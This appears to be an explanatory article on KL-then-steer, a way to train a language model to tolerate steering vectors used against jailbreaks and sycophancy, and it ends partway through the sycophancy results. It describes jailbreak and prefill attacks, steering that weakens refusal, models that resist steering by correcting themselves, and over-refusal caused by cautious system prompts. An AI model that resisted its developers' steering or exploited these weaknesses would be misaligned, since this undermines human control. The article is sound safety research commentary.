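# KL-then-steer: training a language model to tolerate steering vectors

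## What is a steering vector, and why does it harm ordinary answers?

KL-then-steer (KTS) is a method for changing a language model's behavior after its release without making its ordinary answers worse. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, June 2024) introduced it to fix a problem with activation steering, an existing technique that adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. A suitable vector makes a chat model resist more jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. The same vector also worsens the model's answers to benign requests. KTS first trains the model so that its answers to benign requests stay the same under steering, and then steers it. "KL" stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that this training reduces.

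### Hidden states and the vector

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It processes the text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which the next layer reads and updates. Llama-2-chat-7B, the open Meta model that Stickland and colleagues used, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. In the early layers, a hidden state encodes little more than the token's identity, but in later layers it also encodes what the model has inferred from the context, such as the subject, the tone, or whether a request looks harmful.

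Steering rests on the hypothesis that many of these properties correspond to directions: hidden states with the property lie to one side of hidden states without it. To find a direction for refusal, Stickland and colleagues took a public set of requests for bad behaviour, each with one reply that refuses and one that complies. They ran the model on both and recorded the hidden state at the final token. Then, for each layer, they subtracted one average from the other:

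v = (average hidden state over refusing replies) − (average hidden state over complying replies)

Both replies in a pair answer the same request, so the topic largely cancels out and the difference between refusing and complying remains. When the model is in use, the developer multiplies this vector by a steering strength k and adds it to the hidden state h:

h' = h + kv

Stickland and colleagues did this at every token position and in layers 2 to 22, with a separate vector for each layer.

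As an invented example, suppose a hidden state held only two numbers. Two refusing replies give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two complying replies give (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average to (1, 3). The steering vector is (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). A new request produces the hidden state (2, 2). At k = 0.5, steering moves it to (3.5, 1.5), close to the refusing replies, and the model becomes more likely to refuse. At k = 2, steering moves it to (8, 0), far from all four replies. Steering also changes the second number, whatever it stands for, because the refusing and complying replies happened to differ in it and the vector includes that difference along with the one the developer wanted.

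The paper's tables list the strengths with a minus sign, although by the printed formula a positive k should push towards refusal. Presumably the code subtracts in the other order. The damage to ordinary answers depends on the size of k, not its sign.

### Why steer a deployed model?

People keep finding new jailbreaks after a model is released, however much it was tested. The developer can retrain the model, but that changes its behaviour for everyone, including users who never caused a problem and may have built software around the way it answers now. Steering needs no retraining, and the developer can adjust its strength at any time. A server can also add a different vector to each request in a batch, or none at all.

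Stickland and colleagues list uses for steering beyond jailbreaks, such as making a model more cautious once it can search the web or read sensitive documents, making it prefer the local language in some region, or making it less ready to adopt whatever answer the user suggests. They would steer only the requests that a classifier marks as suspicious, but any benign request flagged by mistake would be steered too. They say steering makes a model slightly more cautious but does not come close to eliminating dangerous answers.

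Steering also takes little compute. Adding a vector to a hidden state of d numbers takes about d operations per layer for each token. The natural alternative is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, whose size is set by their rank r. Stickland and colleagues estimate that LoRA takes roughly 2 × r × n times as much compute as a steering vector, where n is the number of weight matrices adapted in each layer and the 2 is there because each adapted matrix needs two small multiplications. For rank 128 on two matrices per layer, the ratio is 2 × 128 × 2 = 512. At rank 1, they had to adapt every matrix in the layer to get good performance. Some of those matrices are large, so together they count as n = 16, and the ratio is 2 × 1 × 16 = 32.

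These ratios overstate the practical gap. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, multiplying by one full-sized square matrix already takes about 4,096 times as much computation as adding a vector, and every layer contains several such matrices. If every request should get the same LoRA addition, a developer can also fold it into the model's weights, after which it takes no extra computation. The stronger argument for steering is therefore that it lets a developer treat each request differently.

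### What steering did to helpfulness

Stickland and colleagues measured the damage with MT-Bench, a test introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, maths and coding. In one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10, and the final score is the average of the 160 scores.

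Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 expert human judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human on which of two answers was better in 85% of cases, while two humans agreed in 81%. GPT-4 was worse at judging maths. In one small test it accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20, and 3 times out of 20 when it had a reference solution. The score combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number and largely omits safety.

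Stickland and colleagues then steered the unmodified Llama-2-chat-7B towards refusal at increasing strengths.

| Steering strength k | MT-Bench score | Change from unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | |
| 0.25 | 6.24 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | −0.48 |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | −1.86 |

The score falls slightly up to a strength of 0.5 and steeply beyond it. Zheng and colleagues reported scores of 6.39 for Vicuna-13B and 4.54 for Alpaca-7B, two early open chat models, and 8.99 for GPT-4. At the highest strength, the model dropped from slightly above Vicuna-13B to about the level of Alpaca-7B. A one-point drop is roughly what Stickland and colleagues would expect from halving the computation used in a model's initial training.

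The paper's table has no error bars, and with 80 questions a difference of 0.29 could be partly noise. A drop of 1.86 is too large to explain that way. Using only mild steering doesn't solve the problem either, since most of the reduction in attack success came only at a strength of 0.75.

### Why the answers get worse

According to the KL-then-steer paper, the loss is unsurprising because steering produces hidden states that the model was "never exposed to during training". Each layer learned to process the outputs the layer below produces from real text. A large enough vector gives the next layer something like the (8, 0) in the example, and training did not determine how the layer should process such an input.

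*Steering Without Side Effects* gives this explanation in a sentence and does not test it separately. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) supports the premise with a proof that, for realistic models, a steered hidden state almost surely matches none that any prompt produces. The proof does not fully explain the damage, because it concerns only exact equality. Even a tiny nudge creates a state that no prompt would produce, yet it does no visible harm, so the distance from natural states must matter too. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes distance in its theory. Natural hidden states cluster near a thin region, and the model is assumed to lose more capability as steering pushes a state further from it. This fits a curve that starts gently and then falls. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) proposes a related repair, using a separate generative model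 to move steered hidden states back towards the natural range while keeping their meaning.

A refusal vector might instead lower an MT-Bench score by making the model refuse too much, since a refusal to write a blog post about Hawaii gets a low score. Over-refusal is the intended effect applied to the wrong requests, whereas general damage makes answers worse even when the model does answer.

Some of the evidence points to general damage. Stickland and colleagues also steered the same model with vectors against sycophancy, the habit of adopting an answer because the user suggested it. Those vectors are unrelated to refusal, but the MT-Bench score still fell from 6.53 to 6.45 at k = 1 and to 6.13 at k = 1.5. The refusal vector caused a much larger loss, and it remains unclear how much of it comes from each of the two causes. When the researchers tried cautious system prompts (standing instructions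 placed before the conversation), they read the outputs and found too many refusals of benign requests, but they report no such check for steering.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes experiments on Llama 3.1 8B that strengthened individual features linked to refusal in the model's hidden state. As the researchers strengthened these features further, the model refused more unsafe prompts, but it also refused more safe prompts and scored lower on standard benchmarks.

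### Newer methods

Llama-2-chat-7B dates from 2023, and taking the mean difference is about the simplest way to compute a steering vector. Newer results are mixed on whether steering generally causes this damage.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) reports more favourable results. It tested five steering methods, including the mean difference, on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The goal was to make the models refuse fewer harmless requests, the reverse of Stickland's aim. Fluency, general knowledge and school maths showed no statistically significant loss, except for one method on one model, where accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 62% to about 33%. Tuning may explain much of this. Goyal and Daumé III chose each strength on separate validation data to balance compliance with harmless requests against compliance with harmful ones, and Llama-2-chat-7B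 also lost little at low strengths. They did not have a judge grade the quality of open-ended answers, which is where the loss on MT-Bench appeared.

A broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), is less favourable. It introduces SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. One measures the intended effect, eleven measure side effects (any other changes, from worse maths to more social bias), and three measure how far a method depends on the language of the prompt and on its training data. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 19 steering methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model and compared them with two prompting methods, plus LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning. The task was to make answers bring in a given concept, whether or not it suited the question.

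Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect as steering strength increased. No steering method balanced the two better than a well-written prompt, because any that expressed the concept more strongly also did more harm on average. The simple mean difference did poorly. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered relevance by 0.38 and fluency by 0.14. The prompt raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance and fluency by 0.04 each. Methods that learn their intervention through training tended to do better than the mean difference, but not better than the prompt.

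An average over eleven metrics depends on their weights, so Yang and colleagues drew random weights a million times. In more than 99% of the draws, no method beat the prompt on both counts. When they let a few metrics dominate, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

They found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the concept, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Distance from familiar hidden states cannot alone explain this. Part of the side effect must depend on what else the vector's direction encodes, like the second number in the example.

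SteerScope tests steering towards concepts, not refusal, and its 23 methods don't include KTS. Its ranking may not hold for refusal, because it is easy to get a model to mention a concept by prompting it. In the tests by Stickland and colleagues, both cautious system prompts reduced Llama-2-chat-7B's helpfulness more than even the strongest vector did.

### Steering can weaken safety

A steering vector can make a model easier to attack without changing its ordinary scores. The vectors of Goyal and Daumé III barely changed how the models handled plain harmful requests, but they made all four models more vulnerable to jailbreaks because they are designed to discourage refusal. The mean-difference vector reduced Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses to jailbreak prompts from 55% to 27%.

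It is less obvious for vectors unrelated to refusal. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci studied mean-difference vectors for three traits: acceptance of correction, power-seeking and self-awareness. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer, and averaged it over the three traits and seven attack scenarios.

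| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

On the two Qwen models, most of the harm came from steering that strengthened the traits, while steering that suppressed them often made attacks less successful. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering in either direction did harm.

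An earlier audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), had traced the problem to interference with the model's refusal behaviour, and had also found more refusals of benign prompts. Removing the known refusal direction from the vector only partly helped. When Li and Kasneci tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell only from 35.0% to 33.6%. So they used an optimiser to search for the direction whose removal best restored refusals of harmful requests, while keeping the vector's effect on the trait and not increasing refusals of benign requests.

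Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the vector that points along it. If the harmful direction in the two-number example were (0, 1), the vector (3, −1) would become (3, 0). The last column of the table shows the results after one such subtraction. The repaired vectors had on average 105% of their original effect on the trait in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the harm to safety could be separated from the vector's intended effect. The constraints were necessary, because false refusals rose by about 50 percentage points in a test on Llama-3.1-8B without them.

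Li and Kasneci correct the vector without changing the model, whereas KTS retrains the model to tolerate the uncorrected vector.

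## How does KL-then-steer train a model to tolerate steering?

KTS fine-tunes the model with steering vectors applied. It trains the steered model to match the original, unsteered model's next-token probabilities at each token of ordinary conversations. Those probabilities are the training target, so nobody has to write ideal answers or label requests as harmful.

### The loss

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. KL divergence measures how far one such distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

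D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens of P × ln(P / Q)

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The example below uses invented numbers and a model with only three possible tokens. The user has asked for a travel blog post, and steering towards refusal makes the model more likely to start its reply with "Sorry".

| First token | Original | Steered, before training | Steered, after training |
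|---|---|---|---|
| "Hawaii" | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence from the original (nats) | | 0.33 | 0.013 |

Before training, the divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about −0.224 + 0 + 0.555 = 0.33. Training has brought the steered probabilities close to the original ones, but they still differ.

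Swapping P and Q in the first comparison gives 0.25, so their order matters. KTS puts the steered distribution first, so the loss is highest when steering makes a previously unlikely token likely. If steering raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, that token alone adds 0.46 nats. The loss therefore heavily penalizes sudden refusals and garbled words.

Stickland and colleagues average this divergence over steering vectors v, drawn at random from a distribution V. For a text x, the loss is:

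L(x) = average over v of D(model in training, steered with v ‖ original model, unsteered)

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows that the divergence for a whole reply is a sum of these per-token terms, each averaged over the reply openings that the steered model would write. That paper uses the divergence to limit the steering, without changing the model. The KTS algorithm draws requests together with existing answers, which suggests that it compares the two models on those answers rather than on text the steered model writes. If so, the training does not cover how a steered model continues after it begins its own reply badly.

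### One training step

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Decide at random whether to steer this batch of conversations. In the final version, 12.5% of batches get no vector and go straight to step 5.
2. Pick a concept at random, such as crime or anger.
3. Pick 5 to 10 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence about that concept and one about something harmless, such as tennis or science. Subtract the average hidden states to get a vector for each layer, as with the refusal vector.
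4. Multiply the vector by a random number between −c and c, where c is the maximum steering strength.
5. Run the batch, with the vector added if there is one, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

Each batch uses only one vector, so the loss is averaged over different vectors across many batches. Two draws of the same concept usually use different sentences and give slightly different vectors, which makes it harder for the model to adapt to just a short list of vectors.

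The random sign in step 4 prevents the model from learning to counter a vector v by always shifting its hidden states by −v. That shift would cancel steering by +v, but it would double the effect of steering by −v and change the model's answers when no vector was present. To reduce the loss in all three cases, the model has to become less sensitive to the vector in either direction.

Stickland and colleagues do not report the value of c, so it is unclear whether training covered the strengths they later used against jailbreaks, which went up to 0.75.

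### Why train on crime and anger?

KTS training never uses the vector that later protects the model, which comes from refusing and complying replies. The paper does not explain why, but its purpose suggests that one round of training has to prepare the model for vectors nobody has computed yet, because a developer wants to respond to problems that appear after release. Stickland and colleagues present this as a feature of the method, and they tested it by also steering the same KTS model against sycophancy.

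Using the refusal vector in training could also teach the model to ignore the vector that the developer wants to use. Concept vectors make this less likely but may not prevent it entirely. Stickland and colleagues tried the full set of concepts and a narrower set containing only those whose vectors had made the model comply with harmful requests in early tests. They expected the narrower set to do less harm to general ability. But a vector that weakens refusal when added may strengthen it when subtracted, and the training did both. Some training vectors could therefore lie along nearly the same line as the refusal vector. The paper does not report how closely they align.

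### Settings and variants

Stickland and colleagues trained on 200,000 examples from UltraChat, a public collection of synthetic conversations. They went through the data once, in batches of 16, which took about 13,000 steps. They fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 128 and a learning rate of 0.00001, because lower rates had worked better in early trials. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU.

That takes much less compute than training a model from scratch, but more than direct preference optimization (DPO), the alternative they compared it with. DPO trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Their DPO run used 768 examples, half of them about refusing harmful requests, and finished in about 50 minutes. KTS has to teach the model to tolerate many vectors across many kinds of conversation, but a developer only has to run it once and can then change vectors freely.

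They compared four versions of KTS by their MT-Bench scores:

| Concepts | Batches left unsteered | MT-Bench, no vector applied |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow set | 12.5% | 6.63 |
| Narrow set | none | 6.44 |
| Broad set | 12.5% | 6.49 |
| Broad set | none | 6.44 |

The original model scored 6.53. Stickland and colleagues chose the first version for all their other experiments. They think unsteered batches help because a model always trained with a vector adapts too closely to having one. This makes sense because only those batches directly penalize changes in the model's normal behaviour.

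The evidence for it is thin, however. All four scores are within 0.19 points of each other. The winning version even beat the original model, which it was trained to imitate, so a difference of 0.1 may well be noise. Choosing the best of four scores also slightly favours KTS in later comparisons on the same test. The models were not steered in this comparison, so it measures how well each version kept its normal abilities but not how well it tolerates steering.

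The researchers tried two other training objectives. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the original model's outputs. It worked less well in early experiments, probably because a written answer contains only one token at each position, while KL divergence uses the probabilities of all possible tokens. In the example above, the training text might contain only "Hawaii", which doesn't show that "The" should keep its probability of 0.2. The second objective used a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. It gave similar results but took about ten times as long. The paper has no scores for either.

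### Why doesn't the training cancel steering?

If KTS makes the steered model behave like the original, it should remove the benefit of steering along with the damage. A steered model with zero loss on every possible input would answer jailbreaks exactly as the original model does without steering.

Stickland and colleagues accept that, in theory, the training weakens the effect of steering on any behaviour, but they found that vectors still had a strong effect on jailbreaks. They attribute this to the training requests, which come from a general question-and-answer dataset and look very different from jailbreaks. The training reduces the vectors' effect on ordinary questions, and this reduction doesn't fully carry over to very different prompts.

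If this is right, steering would protect least against harmful requests that read like the everyday UltraChat conversations used in training. It might also still worsen answers to benign requests that look unlike UltraChat, such as those in a rare language or with an unusual format.

The paper does not test the explanation directly. One test would be to apply the same vector to prompts ranging from ordinary questions to obvious jailbreaks, and measure how much it changes the output on each before and after KTS. If the explanation is right, training should make less difference on less familiar prompts.

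The sycophancy experiment doesn't fit this account very well. Its prompts are multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. They look much more like ordinary requests than jailbreaks do, yet steering still worked on them after KTS. Steering may have kept working because the format was unfamiliar or because the anti-sycophancy vector differed too much from the training vectors. KTS may also leave a small steering effect on all prompts. Such an effect would change little in an answer about Hawaii, but it could change the response when the model is close to refusing or to choosing another option. The published experiments don't separate these possibilities.

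In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that some resisted by interrupting themselves and returning to the question while the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B did so explicitly 3.8% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of self-correction strengthened the behaviour. The researchers warn that this resistance could also interfere with helpful steering, because the model cannot distinguish it from unhelpful steering.

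### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed another way to train with vectors, called preventative steering, in their 2025 work on persona vectors. Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model learns from data that might teach it that trait, then removes the vector and runs the model without steering. KTS, by contrast, trains the model so that the developer can steer it later.

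*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz et al., 2026) tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with training data full of malicious advice. A language model scored the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.3 after fine-tuning with the "evil" vector at strength 2, and 2.8 at strength 9. The vector's direction matters, because a random vector of the same size as the strength-2 one barely lowered the score.

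At these strengths, the vector pushes the hidden states further towards the trait than the training data require, so training shifts them back the other way. That shift remains after the vector is removed. Grant and colleagues found that the trained model's hidden states lay further from "evil" than the starting model's. The method can also block harmless learning. When all the malicious answers were in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals, compared with 50.8% with the vector at strength 2. Higher strengths blocked the capitals altogether.

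A model can acquire this lean even when the data contain nothing bad. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on its own answers, which by themselves should teach it nothing new. When they applied a sycophancy or hallucination vector during training, the model's score for that trait later fell from its normal level to about zero. KTS also trains a model to reproduce its own behaviour under a vector, but any such lean in a KTS model would be an unwanted change for every user. Preventative steering always pushes in the same direction, so training can compensate with a fixed shift. KTS discourages a fixed shift by randomising the vector's sign and leaving some batches unsteered.

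When used for its own purpose, preventative steering can preserve more of what a model has learned than steering in use. Chen and Arditi taught the model 1,000 new facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Without either method, it answered 93% of questions about the new facts correctly. When hallucination was brought back to its original level, it answered 79% correctly with preventative steering and 37% with steering in use.

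Preventative steering, like steering in use, can change a model's safety while its general test scores stay steady. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried sycophancy and hallucination vectors on three models. Accuracy on a general knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs. The hallucination vector changed refusal far more. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced attack success from 72.3% to 4.4%, though fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably already weakened refusal. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction differed between safety tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test, while compliance with unsafe requests fell on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences are uncertain.

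This matters for KTS because its loss covers ordinary conversations and doesn't directly limit how refusal changes. Stickland and colleagues tested the KTS model without a steering vector, and their jailbreaks succeeded about as often as they did on the original model.

### Training models to detect vectors

Applying steering vectors during training does not by itself make a model resist them. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a steering vector was present and which concept it represented. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts outside its training set and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models reported a vector on unsteered prompts.

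The researchers then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the targeted wrong answer more often than before the detection training. The increase ranged from 4.3 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B to 25.4 for Gemma 2 9B.

This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers made no sense. The trained models remained fluent under the same vector, and their fluent answers were disproportionately the wrong ones that the vector favoured. A defender using a helpful vector would welcome less general damage with the intended effect still in place. The result makes the central hope behind KTS more plausible, although the training objective was different.

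The training seriously harmed the models in other ways. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1% before the training. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions without a vector, but they did not prevent this harm. Those examples came from an outside dataset, whereas KTS trains the model to match its original probabilities in every batch, which is a more direct safeguard.

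Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that for a model to resist steering, it would have to be trained to give correct outputs despite the vector. KTS trains models to do almost exactly that on benign requests, so their finding that detecting steering didn't make models resist it offers little reassurance that KTS won't.

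## How well did it work in the paper's own tests?

Stickland and colleagues tested the KTS model against two kinds of attack, measured its helpfulness with MT-Bench, and steered it away from sycophancy. KTS training made steering less damaging, most clearly at moderate strength. But ordinary safety fine-tuning protected the model better against the same attacks. The paper's abstract reports a 44% reduction in jailbreaks, but that figure matches none of the paper's published results.

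### The two attack tests

For the jailbreak test, the researchers listed 14 categories of bad behaviour and had language models write roughly 20 to 40 requests for each. Ten categories concern bias, such as race or age bias. The other four are illegal activity, power-seeking, false claims about the model's abilities, and claims to have feelings. The researchers edited some requests by hand to make them more explicit, because the models tended to write harmless ones.

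They then applied ten jailbreak formats, templates that fit around any request, to requests about illegal activity, race bias and nationality bias. They kept these formats out of training to imitate attacks that appear after a model's release. The final test mixes the jailbroken requests with the plain requests from all 14 categories.

If every request in the three categories was put into all ten formats, the jailbreak test has between about 900 and 1,800 prompts, and nearly a third of them (14 of every 44) are plain requests with no jailbreak. The paper has no separate results for the two kinds of prompt, so it is unclear how well steering worked against jailbreaks alone.

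GPT-3.5 graded each answer from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as a successful attack. Its instructions were to imagine a chatbot for a family-friendly company, so some fairly mild answers count as successful attacks. For example, a model could get a 3 for claiming an ability it doesn't have. The grader also had to treat nonsense as harmless, so a vector can lower the attack success rate by making the model incoherent.

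In the second test, a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, so to refuse, the model has to break off a harmful answer that has already begun. The researchers used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and had a model without safety training write the openings. GPT-4 rated how fully each answer complied on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack. Each request therefore accounts for two percentage points of the success rate.

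### Steering with and without KTS training

| Model | Strength k | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KTS | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

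At a steering strength of 0.75, the original and KTS models had identical attack success rates, so the training had not cancelled the protection that steering provides. The KTS model was more helpful, scoring 5.17 on MT-Bench against the original's 4.67. Steering had lowered the original model's score by 1.86 points, and KTS recovered 0.50 of them, a little over a quarter.

KTS looks much better at 0.5, where it had its strongest result in the paper. The KTS model scored 6.43 for helpfulness on MT-Bench, against 6.05 for the original model, and jailbreaks succeeded 17.7% of the time, against 19.3%. The original model reached a similar jailbreak rate only at 0.75, where its MT-Bench score was 4.67, 1.76 points below the KTS model's score at 0.5.

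It depends on small differences in jailbreak success, however. With 900 to 1,800 independent prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two such rates would be about 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points. The gap between the two models at 0.5 is 1.6 points, and even the strongest vector lowered the original model's rate by 2.7. Both models answered the same prompts, so the comparison is more precise than this margin implies. But the jailbroken prompts share only ten formats, so they are weaker evidence about new jailbreaks than their number implies.

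The advantage at 0.5 did not extend to the prefill attack, which succeeded on 44 of the 50 requests against the KTS model and 43 against the original. Raising the strength to 0.75 reduced both counts to 37. For the KTS model, that increase lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.26 points and jailbreak success by only 0.1 percentage points. A strength of 0.5 therefore suits a developer who worries mainly about jailbreaks, but protection against prefill attacks requires 0.75, where KTS helps least.

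The MT-Bench differences are easier to trust. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured how much MT-Bench scores vary by chance. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 6.09 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, with a 95% interval of ±0.20 for one answer per question. If the KTS scores are about as uncertain, two of them have to differ by roughly 0.28 for the gap to stand out from noise. The KTS model's leads of 0.38 and 0.50 over the equally steered original are larger than that. The 0.10 gap between the unsteered original and the KTS model steered at 0.5 is smaller, so moderate steering after KTS may not lower the score at all, or may lower it somewhat more than the table shows.

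MT-Bench scores also depend on the judge. The same Qwen model averaged 5.99 with one judge and 8.39 with another, so the size of a gap between scores can only be interpreted relative to the judge that gave them.

### The 44% figure

In their abstract, Stickland and colleagues write that their best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks while keeping the model almost as helpful as the original. In the introduction, they put the loss of helpfulness at 1.5%. Cutting a jailbreak success rate of 20.3% by 44% would leave about 11.4%, but no row in the paper's tables has that rate.

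The table below shows the steered KTS model that matches the stated loss and the two steered combinations of KTS with DPO fine-tuning.

| Method | Jailbreak success | Reduction from 20.3% | MT-Bench | Loss from 6.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTS, k = 0.5 | 17.7% | 13% | 6.43 | 1.5% |
| KTS with rank-128 DPO, k = 0.125 | 13.5% | 33% | 6.30 | 3.5% |
| KTS with rank-1 DPO, k = 0.125 | 10.6% | 48% | 6.10 | 6.6% |

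KTS alone at 0.5 has the 1.5% loss of helpfulness stated in the introduction, but it reduced jailbreak success by 13%, not 44%. In their conclusion, the researchers attribute the 44% reduction to KTS combined with DPO. One of those combinations reduced jailbreak success by less than 44% and the other by more, and both lost more than twice as much helpfulness as the introduction states. The closest result in the tables is a 43% reduction from a cautious system prompt, without KTS or steering, but that prompt cut the MT-Bench score almost in half.

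Stickland and colleagues repeated the 44% figure, without a breakdown, in the abstract for a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on safe generative AI. The published results do not explain the mismatch. They support a reduction of about 13% for KTS with almost no loss of helpfulness, and larger reductions only when DPO is added.

### Fine-tuning and system prompts

Most of the effect in those combinations comes from DPO. Its refusal examples came from the same pairs of replies that were used to produce the refusal vector, so the comparison shows what happens when a developer fine-tunes on the refusal data instead of turning it into a vector. The other training examples were UltraChat requests, with GPT-4's answer as the better one and Llama-2-chat-7B's own answer as the worse one.

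| Method | Strength k | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-128 DPO | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Rank-128 DPO | 0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
| KTS with rank-128 DPO | 0 | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 |
| KTS with rank-128 DPO | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |
| Rank-1 DPO | 0 | 12.9% | 76% | 6.20 |
| Rank-1 DPO | 0.125 | 7.7% | 72% | 6.01 |
| KTS with rank-1 DPO | 0 | 13.8% | 80% | 6.31 |
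| KTS with rank-1 DPO | 0.125 | 10.6% | 72% | 6.10 |

Rank-128 DPO without steering scored 6.43 on MT-Bench, the same as the KTS model steered at 0.5. It was safer on both tests. Jailbreaks succeeded 14.3% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the KTS model, and the prefill attack succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 88%. Its training was also much shorter.

The researchers combined the two methods by adding the DPO fine-tuning to the KTS model's weights without further training. They describe the result as a better trade-off between safety and helpfulness than DPO alone. Compared with unsteered rank-128 DPO, the combined model with steering lowered jailbreak success by 0.8 percentage points and stopped one more prefill attack, but scored 0.13 points lower on MT-Bench. These differences are small enough that they could all be due to chance.

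Adding KTS to rank-1 DPO does not look worthwhile. The lowest jailbreak rate in the paper, 7.7%, came from rank-1 DPO with a weak vector and no KTS training. With KTS, the rate at the same strength was 10.6%, and the MT-Bench score was only 0.09 higher. A model already fine-tuned for safety may need so little steering that KTS has little damage to prevent. Stickland and colleagues found that vectors stronger than 0.125 did not further reduce attack success on the DPO models. They suggest that the vector and the fine-tuning overlap because they come from similar data.

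The cautious system prompts reduced jailbreaks but hurt the model's general performance much more. One told the model that the next instruction seemed suspicious, and the other that the user had been flagged, so both cast doubt on every request, including the harmless ones in MT-Bench. Jailbreak success fell to 11.6% and 15.2%, but MT-Bench scores fell to 3.54 and 4.44 as the model refused too many benign requests. The prompts barely affected the prefill attack, which still succeeded 90% and 88% of the time. The researchers did not try a milder wording, so these results don't show that prompting in general is a bad option.

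Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is useful on top of fine-tuning but does not replace it, even with KTS. They see flexibility as steering's advantage, but avoiding another training run saves little time when the DPO run takes 50 minutes.

### Sycophancy

The researchers also steered the same KTS model against sycophancy, without retraining it. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which they modified so that the user suggests a randomly chosen answer. They built the steering vector from 40 separate examples, each with one reply that chose the suggested answer and one that chose the correct answer.

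| Model | Strength k | Chose the suggested answer | Correct, with a suggestion | Correct, no suggestion | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 71% | 28% | 35% | 6.53 |
| Original | 1 | 41% | 37% | 37% | 6.45 |
| Original | 1.5 | 28% | 33% | 33% | 6.13 |
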